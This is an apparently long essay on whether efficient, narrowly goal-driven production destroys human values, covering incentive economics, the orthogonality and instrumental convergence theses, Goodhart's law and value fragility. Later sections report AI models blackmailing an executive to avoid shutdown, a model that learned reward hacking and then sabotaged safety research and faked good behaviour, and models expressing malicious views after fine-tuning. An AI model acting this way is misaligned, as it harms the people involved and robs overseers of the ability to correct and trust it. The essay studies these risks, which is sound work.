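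Breeders could bring back the lost traits only because wild tomatoes and heirlooms still carried the genes. By the 1960s, according to Schouten and colleagues, commercial varieties had about a tenth of the genetic diversity of their ancestors. If growers everywhere had planted only those varieties and nobody had kept the others, later buyers could not have got the old flavours back, whatever they offered to pay.

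### Working horses

American farmers once needed horses to pull ploughs, reapers and wagons. Around 1915 the country had about 26 million horses and mules, and farmers used more than a fifth of the harvested cropland to grow feed for them. By 1960 about three million were left. Over the same years, the number of tractors on farms rose from a few tens of thousands to more than four million.

The replacement took decades because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They could plough an open field, but they were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. The Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in 1924, had enough clearance and a narrow enough front to do both. Once machines could do every task, a farmer no longer had to keep a team of horses. Tractors also used no fuel when they weren't working, and land that had grown oats for horses could grow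 food for sale.

Horses had been numerous because production needed their work, but that need almost entirely disappeared, so their usefulness gave them no lasting protection. Whether the decline in their numbers was a loss depends partly on what their lives were like, and many worked hard under careless drivers.

The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimates that the number of horses later recovered to between six and seven million. People now keep most of them for riding, showing or racing. The number recovered because people with money wanted horses for their own sake, and demand for farm work contributed almost nothing.

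### Workers paid for one measured task

Employers can narrow production simply by changing how they pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a builder divides effort between speed, *s*, which the customer can measure, and care, *c*, which the customer can't. The builder finds the two equally tiring, so the cost of effort depends only on the total. If the customer pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of speed, the builder chooses *s* and *c* to maximise

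*bs* − *C*(*s* + *c*),

where *C* is the cost of effort. A unit of care costs as much as a unit of speed and earns nothing, so any bonus above zero, however small, makes the builder put all effort into speed.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work even without a bonus, because idleness is unpleasant too. Let *C* = (*s* + *c* − 4)²/2, so that the builder is happiest with four units of effort. With no bonus, the builder supplies four units and doesn't mind how they are split, so the customer can ask for two of each. With a bonus of 2, the builder supplies six units, all of them speed. If the house is worth *s* times *c* to the customer, its value falls from 4 to 0, and the best bonus in this case is zero.

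The result holds only when working faster makes it harder for the worker to be careful. If doing one task makes the other easier, paying for the measured task can increase both. Field studies have found examples of both situations.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories bonuses for quantity and secretly checked the quality of what they made. They had more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Workers who normally earned a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, but quality fell sharply. Workers who already earned piece rates produced slightly more, with no effect on quality. This largely fits the model, because the bonus made less difference to workers already paid by quantity.

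Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found no such loss in Indian primary schools. In randomly chosen schools in Andhra Pradesh, teachers earned bonuses if their pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, those pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. A child who reads well can learn more from a science book, so gains in the subjects that earned bonuses helped pupils in those that didn't. It probably also helped that the tests included questions pupils couldn't answer by rote.

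Schools don't always produce this result. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a Kenyan programme that gave teachers prizes for good exam scores. Teachers held extra sessions to prepare for the exams, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework. Scores on the rewarded exams rose, but the gains didn't last after the programme ended.

When quality does fall, an employer can often restore it by making someone bear the cost of bad work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. Output per worker rose by about 44% after the company began to pay by the windscreen, partly because this attracted faster workers. Careless work didn't become a serious problem, because an installer who fitted a windscreen badly had to fit it again without extra pay. The remedy worked because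 people soon notice a leaking windscreen. It would be harder to apply to teaching, because a teacher who leaves children bored with learning may never hear about it.

### Two centuries of economic growth

In the modern economy as a whole, however, productivity has risen enormously since 1800, and people have gained more of most things they value. James Riley's historical estimates put global life expectancy at about 29 years in 1800, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The Times They Are Not Changin'*, estimate that full-time workers in industrialising countries worked roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870. By 2000 the figure was well below 2,000 in nearly all of those countries. Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, found that the number of product varieties the United States imported tripled between 1972 and 2001.

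These figures are a problem for the claim that efficiency by itself drives out what people value. The most likely explanation for them is that buyers wanted long lives, free time and variety, and had the money to pay for them. As their incomes rose, they spent some of the gain on medicine, travel and music, and took some of it as shorter hours. Governments answerable to the same people built sewers, paid for vaccination and limited the working day. Because so many people wanted these goods, the economy never had the narrow goal that the claim requires.

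Most people had money to spend because producers needed their labour. An employer who wanted more cloth had to hire weavers, and a rival who wanted the same weavers had to offer them more. Workers, unlike horses, could also gain influence by striking. Even so, the gains could take a long time to reach them. Robert Allen calculates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages barely moved. Wages caught up later in the century, helped by the continued demand for labour.

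Planters on the Caribbean sugar islands depended entirely on enslaved people. Being needed did not protect the enslaved, because they earned no wages and could not refuse to work or leave. Planters provided food and rest only as far as this made sugar more profitable, and while the Atlantic slave trade lasted, many found it cheaper to buy another person than to keep one alive. On most of the islands, deaths exceeded births throughout that period, and planters replaced those who died by buying more captives from Africa.

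The opposite case would be an economy that no longer needed human labour but in which people still owned land, shares or other wealth. They could keep buying what they valued as long as they had enough wealth to compete with other buyers. Small groups have lived this way on rents or oil revenue, but always by trading with economies that ran on human work. No large economy has done without human labour, so two centuries of growth cannot show how people would fare without it, especially those who owned little.

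## Can a capable producer have any goal at all?

Over the last two centuries, production was directed mostly by the goals of people who wanted many different things. The claim that efficient production yields little of what humans value requires an extremely capable producer with goals that are narrow or foreign to human values. Perhaps no such producer could exist. If greater capability brought better goals, a producer skilled enough to put every resource to its best use would also be wise enough to spare the skylarks, and efficient production would by itself tend to yield what humans value.

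In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", a view he called the orthogonality thesis. On this view, greater capability does not bring better goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, which a producer needs. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

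The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a highly intelligent producer that wants only wheat.

### Arguments for the thesis

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A farmer who learns that draining a pond will kill the newts will stop only if she cares about newts, or about something that depends on them. If Hume was right, a producer could learn every fact without acquiring any particular goal.

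Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate people by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire could override them. A mind might also become very intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or plan well without anything like human beliefs and desires.

Decision theory offers a more direct argument. A standard planning procedure chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

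EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and *U*(*o*) is how highly the goal ranks that outcome. Suppose a planner predicts that draining and ploughing the farmer's wettest hectare will bring the harvest to 80 tonnes with no meadow, and that leaving it alone will give 72 tonnes and one hectare of meadow. If *U* counts tonnes of wheat, the planner recommends draining. If *U* counts hectares of meadow, it recommends leaving the hectare alone. The predictions are equally good in both cases, and a better forecaster would serve either goal better.

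Brains and neural networks have no separate component where someone could put a new *U*, so *General purpose intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013) gives arguments that don't depend on one. One argument uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone of ordinary intelligence with a goal *G* could ask it what each available action would lead to, and pick the one that served *G* best. Together they would pursue *G* with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks this impossible has to explain why only agents with certain goals could get accurate predictions.

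Armstrong also argues against the idea that all minds drift towards the same goal as they become more intelligent. If the drift were unavoidable, designers who tried to prevent it would always fail, even if a whole society worked on the problem for a million years with enormous resources. That is hard to believe, though Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for systems that people could really build. He also points out that brilliant scientists have included both humanitarians and murderers, but this is weaker evidence because their brains and upbringings are much like everyone else's.

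### Possible, easy to build, or likely

These arguments support the view that a highly capable mind could have a strange goal. They give less support to the view that such a mind would be no harder to build than one with human goals, and hardly any to the view that people are likely to build one.

Bostrom presents the thesis as a claim about what is possible, and notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent any chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky has defended a stronger version, that building an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Bostrom also suggests that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write goals in code, since an instruction to count grains of sand is short and nobody can write down everything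 humans value. It is less clear for systems that learn from human writing, where the easiest goals to instil may be the ones most common in the training material.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who defend the possibility of capable minds with goals foreign to ours and then write as if they had shown hostile machines to be likely. Something can be possible without being likely. A printer can print any sequence of letters, for example, but most of what people print is in some human language. The possibility of a capable producer with a foreign goal is enough to refute the idea that skill at production brings good values with it, but it doesn't show that any actual economy will have such a producer.

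### Would a wise producer see that its goal was bad?

Some philosophers think that moral truths exist regardless of what anyone wants. If so, a sufficiently intelligent producer might discover them, as it might discover theorems, and stop covering the land with wheat. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this requires three things: there is an objective morality, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it moves the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but he thinks it would be wrong to rule that out.

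Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps or responds to moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom defends the thesis partly by defining intelligence narrowly. It remains uncertain whether a real mind could master everything that production requires and still be irrational in the way Parfit thought this man was.

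An objective morality might also recognise only one good. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine discovers that pleasure is the only good and that more of it is always better. The machine would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are poor at this, so it would replace them. Bostrom considered reserving the Milky Way for humans and using the rest of the accessible universe for pleasure. A hedonist would regret the exception, while someone who valued friendship or knowledge would see the rest of the universe being used to maximise a single good.

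There may also be a middle ground between complete freedom of goals and a single true morality. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a mind's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the mind reflects. The point could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, or in only one place if reflection always leads to the one true morality. But there might also be a few dozen stopping places, and a producer's original goal would then determine which one it reached.

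Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use the word "intelligence" in two ways. They find orthogonality plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. But they argue that a machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. They then imagine a superhuman Go program that works out it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. They see no reason why a program that can think that far beyond the board couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning. The philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar complaint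 in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He calls it the "wise fool problem", because many arguments rely on machines that are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't.

Häggström agrees that the program could consider such thoughts, but he doesn't think it would act on them. It would compare winning at Go with any other goal by the only standard it has, which is how many games it will win. By that standard, changing its goal nearly always looks like a mistake. It could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still have no interest in keeping them.

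There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve a goal by giving it up. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine offers a paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom describes a gentler case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it. Changes like these help humans only if someone on their side can offer the agent something or threaten it.

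Häggström's reply works well for a producer with one clear goal. Humans revise their goals partly because they have several that conflict and aren't sure what they want most. A machine or an organisation with mixed goals might revise them too, though it's hard to predict in which direction. Müller and Cannon therefore give a better reason to doubt that real producers will be single-minded than to doubt that a single-minded producer is possible. Even people with plenty of moral understanding don't always let it govern what they produce. Armstrong mentions employees who designed weapons or organised the logistics of genocides because it was their job.

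### Goals that change as a mind grows

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor bound to converge as it grows. She rejects convergence because the rules of rational choice don't specify a utility function, so two perfectly rational agents can still want different things. She rejects full independence because real minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and goals, which stay the same. People state their goals in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. For example, if a farmer wants his bread to be full of "vital force" and then studies chemistry, he has to decide whether he meant protein, freshness or something else, and his old goal doesn't determine the answer. Taylor holds that translating a goal into new concepts in this way changes the goal.

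A producer that foresaw this could try to make the translation as faithful as possible. That would probably be easier for a goal like tonnes of wheat than for justice or beauty, whose meaning people already dispute. If so, Taylor's argument is more worrying for human values than for single-good maximisation, because a growing mind could lose track of what humans meant by justice or beauty while still knowing what counts as wheat.

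The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and holds that intelligence tends to value its own growth. His post *Against Orthogonality* starts from the means that almost any goal requires, such as survival, resources and better thinking. He claims that nature has no other purposes, since every final goal began as a means. He argues that a mind that put some other goal above thinking better would be choosing to stay stupid, and would probably lose a fight with a mind that put better thinking first. *Book Review*, an essay on Land's collected posts, *Xenosystems*, says this argument works against loose versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values humans already have.

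But a paperclip maximiser would also try to think better, because this would help it make paperclips. So the success of minds that improve themselves doesn't show that they value improvement for its own sake. Even if Land is right, an economy devoted to increasing intelligence would have little reason to provide love, dancing or parenting.

### The goals of trained systems

Artificial systems provide some evidence about which goals capable minds acquire in practice. Small systems trained only with rewards have sometimes acquired odd goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program trained to open chests with keys. In a setting with plentiful keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible, which worked during training but caused deforestation elsewhere.

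Language models are different because they first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, and companies then train them further to act as assistants. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked such models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The more capable the models were, the better each model's choices fit a single ranking, and the more similar the rankings were across models. We would not expect this similarity if the models' goals were arbitrary. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned from much the same text.

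Few people would defend some of the rankings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. However, the researchers made it choose between the two options, and such answers can change when a model is allowed to call both equally good.

Models can also come to behave like the worst people in their training material. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that machines should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users requested the flawed code for a security class hardly ever did this. An expanded version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports malicious answers in up to half of cases for some models. *Persona Features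 Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside such models that drove the bad behaviour. In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters.

Training with rewards can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have picked up the idea from human writing that someone who cheats when the rules forbid it is probably bad in other ways too.

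It is less clear that these systems pursue any goal steadily. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) separated models' errors into a consistent part, which could reflect a wrong goal, and a part that varied between attempts. The varying part grew as the models reasoned and acted for longer. In several tests, larger models also made less consistent errors than smaller ones. Such an inconsistent producer would leave considerable slack, though more training might remove it.

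On this evidence, the goals of language models are far from arbitrary. They resemble the goals found in human writing, including those of its villains. The resemblance could fade if companies train models less on human text and more with rewards for finishing tasks. Such rewards led the small systems to pursue keys and cut down trees.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Bostrom argues that a machine with a foreign goal may not be harmless even if the goal is modest, because the machine would probably seek more resources. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, some means help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, keeping the same final goal, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi, for example, could use more matter and energy to build more computers and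 calculate more digits.

Even a goal that sounds limited may not limit the resources a producer uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent with no other use for the resources would continue as long as checking had no downside.

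Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model of this in 2015, which Thorstad describes in his earlier paper. An agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe, and its total utility is the sum of what it gets from each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses no utility by taking resources out of it, so it will take them whenever they would add utility elsewhere, as the wheat farmer did with the hedges and the pond.

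In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't support the conclusions people draw from them. An agent won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents that do pursue resources may stop far short of taking everything. An argument that machines will permanently disempower humanity has to show that a wide range of agents would go that far.

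Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define the power of a position *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being at *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward, present and future, that the agent could collect from there. The number γ, between zero and one, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is an average over the goals it might have. They prove that positions with more options tend to have more power, and that moving towards them is usually the best choice.

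Suppose a machine can shut itself down for good or move to any of three other states and stay there, and each of the four states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in only six of them. A patient machine would avoid shutdown in the other 18.

Thorstad objects that such a count doesn't predict what a particular machine will do. A machine that gives shutdown the highest reward will shut down, however many other reward assignments exist. The count would matter if training could just as easily have produced any of them, but designers' choices and training data make some goals more likely than others. He gives the example of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. It isn't a matter of luck that this person commits no crime against her, even though he could have committed many.

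He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine can only count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the machine's world, so by the same reasoning most machines would go there and stay. If that seems absurd because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what a machine would choose.

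Thorstad offers little evidence of his own about real systems. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. But models don't always act as they talk. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in most of theirs. The scenario left them few other ways to avoid shutdown. They may have been protecting their ability to pursue a goal, or imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off.

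Thorstad's criticism weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the claim about production. He wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about things other than money, but a producer that maximises a single good cares only about that good. It will take any resource that adds more to its output than acquiring the resource takes away. His arguments do make it less likely that such a producer will come to direct an economy, since most agents people build or train may have something like scruples. Bostrom accepts a further limit, which is that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent if its technology is poor or if equally strong rivals already hold them. For example, a farmer who cares only about wheat will have to make do with ten hectares if he has no savings and his neighbours are well armed.

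## How much is lost when the goal differs only slightly from human values?

Hardly anyone shares the goal of only counting grains of sand, but many producers would have goals closer to human values. Companies sell things people want, ministries set targets that usually served some purpose, and language models have picked up goals that resemble those in human writing. Value fragility is the claim that a world strongly optimised for slightly different values would be worth little by one's own values. If so, pursuing a nearly right goal could lose almost as much value as pursuing the goal of producing only wheat.

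Yudkowsky made the best-known case that a small difference could lose almost everything in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He predicted that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth", and he described three minds that each have nearly all human values. The first lacks only boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it might feel that it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. The third values everything except experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether the third kind of mind was possible. He thought there was more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but he didn't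 think this was true of every value.

Yudkowsky argued that a capable mind would not necessarily get bored as humans do, even if boredom is useful. In his view, an efficient mind explores only as much as exploring helps, then spends most of its time repeating the best option it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he regarded as a peculiarity of how they evolved.

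Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole value. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that such examples reveal little about smaller errors. A human face looks badly wrong without a nose, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave the nose out. A system that learned values from examples might likewise get many of them slightly wrong without dropping any. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, repeats her point but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky imagines an exact, thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and expects the value of the result to fall rapidly as the bytes change.

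Grace's comparison has a weakness too. A program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would make a picture classifier as confident as possible. Some of the results looked like television static, yet the classifier, which recognised ordinary photographs well, labelled them as a robin or a cheetah with more than 99% confidence.

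### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Such a target is a proxy objective, a goal that stands in for what someone wants but omits or misweights part of it. In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a reward for each tail. People cut off tails and released the rats to breed, and some even farmed rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* argues that the same pressure arises in governments, markets, evolution and artificial intelligence whenever pursuing a goal depends on optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system.

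In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four reasons that pursuing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. Any measure contains some error, so the option with the highest score is usually one whose error was in its favour. A measure may also track the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Someone may raise the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as holding a match to the thermometer to warm a room. Other people may also manipulate the measure for their own ends, as the rat catchers did.

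The second cause, extremal Goodhart, is the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has found. Suppose the true values of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and someone estimates each value with an error of less than one point, except that for one plan in a million the error is huge, up to a million points. A person who compares ten plans will almost certainly meet none of the huge errors and will pick a plan worth about 9. A person who compares a hundred million plans will meet about a hundred huge errors and pick the plan with the largest. Its true value will be 5 on average, like that of a plan drawn at random. The longer search gives a worse result, even though all but one in a million of the estimates are accurate.

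Without the huge errors, the longer search would have found a plan worth nearly 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse, because the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model for calculating this loss. In the model, the world has *L* attributes, each an amount of something that people value. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and increasing any attribute uses more resources. People's overall value *U* rises with every attribute. The producer's proxy objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and rises with each of those.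 Each attribute has a minimum level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the producer's optimisation converges, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As with the farmer's hedges, any resources an unnamed attribute still used could go to a named one. They remark that this is unsurprising, and that the final state may not even be bad.

Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. Because wellbeing and diversity are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose that all four floors are zero and that the site starts with one unit each of revenue and engagement and seven each of diversity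 and wellbeing. The table shows how the site changes as revenue and engagement rise together.

| State | Sum of the two named attributes | Value if people add the four | Value if people multiply the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

Pursuing the flawed goal does a lot of good through much of the process, because the site began with too little revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the site reaches the best possible state under either way of counting value. Anyone who judged the goal by its results up to that point would have called it excellent. The last step in the table raises the named attributes by only one percent but eliminates the remaining diversity and wellbeing.

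How much the site loses depends on whether the attributes can replace one another. If people add the attributes' values, extra revenue makes up for part of the lost wellbeing, and the final state is still worth 71% of the best one. With this constraint, a goal that includes *J* of *L* attributes always achieves √(*J*/*L*) of the best possible value, so a goal that includes 99 of 100 would lose only half a percent. If people multiply the values instead, leaving out one attribute in a hundred makes the final state worth nothing. Yudkowsky's three examples assume something like multiplication, while a person who thinks that a universe of one endlessly repeated ecstasy would still be wonderful is adding the values.

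A guaranteed minimum of everything would preserve most of the value, even if nobody corrected the goal. For example, if a law kept diversity and wellbeing from falling below 4, the site would stop at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), where the product is 544 out of a possible 625.

Some attributes can fall far below zero, as when a life contains more pain than pleasure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases in which the loss has no limit. It requires, first, that for any level of value *u*, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than *u*. The second condition is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out can fall low enough. Complete optimisation of the proxy then takes value below *u*, however low *u* is. Compactness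 is also necessary for this guarantee. Without it, a producer could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while value kept returning to an acceptable level.

Consider a factory with *x* units of output and *y* units of comfort for its workers, where *x* + *y* = 100. Comfort is negative when the work hurts, and each unit of comfort removed adds one unit of output. People value each unit of comfort at 1, but each extra unit of output matters less to them, so they value total output at √*x*. With 50 units of each, the factory is worth about 57. With no comfort and 100 units of output it is worth 10, and with comfort at −1,000 it is worth about −967. If people valued each unit of output as much as a unit of comfort, the total would always be 100 and they would see no loss. The first condition rules out this one-for-one replacement. In practice, comfort cannot fall without limit, because a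 body under enough strain dies. But lame broiler chickens show that producers can push welfare below zero while output keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to forbid the producer from changing anything the goal doesn't name. On the website this would prevent all harm but also any improvement, since revenue and engagement could grow only by taking room from the other two attributes. The other is to let people revise the goal as they go. At each stage they would name the attributes that currently add the most value for the room they take up, which would lead the site to (5, 5, 5, 5), where they could stop it. This works only if the producer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. If the producer might sacrifice a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, the only policy safe in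 the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### A goal that names everything but weighs it wrongly

A goal could respond to every attribute that people care about and still be slightly wrong, because it is simpler than their actual values. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth discusses when maximising a proxy does harm, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory at all. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) says that Neth found the earlier model insightful but criticised it for considering only goals that omit attributes.

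Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion by studying goals that rise with every valued attribute but trade the attributes off at different rates from those people would choose. When resources are limited, every point on the frontier, however little people value it, is the best possible one for some goal of this kind. The worst point on the frontier therefore determines how bad the outcome can be. On the website, that point has ten units of one attribute and none of the others, which is worth 10 if people add the attributes and zero if they multiply them. In an example from the paper, a restaurant's owners want to serve many meals and satisfy their customers, and they train a machine to pursue both goals. The machine could still serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

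This theorem shows only that such goals exist. Suppose the website's system maximises a weighted sum of the four attributes and gives too much weight to the first.

| Weight on the first attribute (the others have 1) | Share of the best value if people add | Share of the best value if people multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 94% | 65% |
| 10 | 64% | 1.5% |

Here a small error causes almost no loss, and the loss becomes severe only when the error is large, because the constraint is curved. On a straight frontier with one-for-one exchange, a weight of 1.1 would put everything into the first attribute. A slightly wrong weight is therefore most dangerous when resources are easy to move between uses and people need some of everything.

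Cross and colleagues also consider goals that are right about nearly every state of the world and wrong about a few. For example, a machine might control two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The machine's goal gives the first three the same ratings but rates the collision at 1, so the machine crashes the trains. They prove that in a world described by continuous quantities, however small and rare the errors a test tolerates, some catastrophic goal will pass it. Such a goal could match people's actual values except that it gives the highest ratings to a tiny range of states around the worst possible one. A random test would almost never check those states, but a powerful optimiser would seek them out.

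They concede that a goal built this way isn't natural, and that they haven't shown such goals to be likely. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but how probable this makes any particular goal depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

### How much information a safe goal needs

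People could rule out the spikes by providing more information about what they value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for goals that judge only outcomes. They use two benchmarks. A robot with untrained controls has no information about the world or about people's wishes, and it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot with a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes would rearrange the world into something that people would probably hate. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. In simplified form, the information that a safe goal must contain about people's values is

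*I* ≥ *D*/*p*.

*D* measures, in bits, how far the threshold is above the result of the unrelated goal. *p* is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over the circumstances it might face, of bringing about the single outcome that is easiest to secure. A low *p* raises the requirement because the goal must rank many alternatives correctly in case the first choices are unattainable.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where an unrelated goal achieves 0.001, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the goal needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far too large to supply. They think specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal would need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes.

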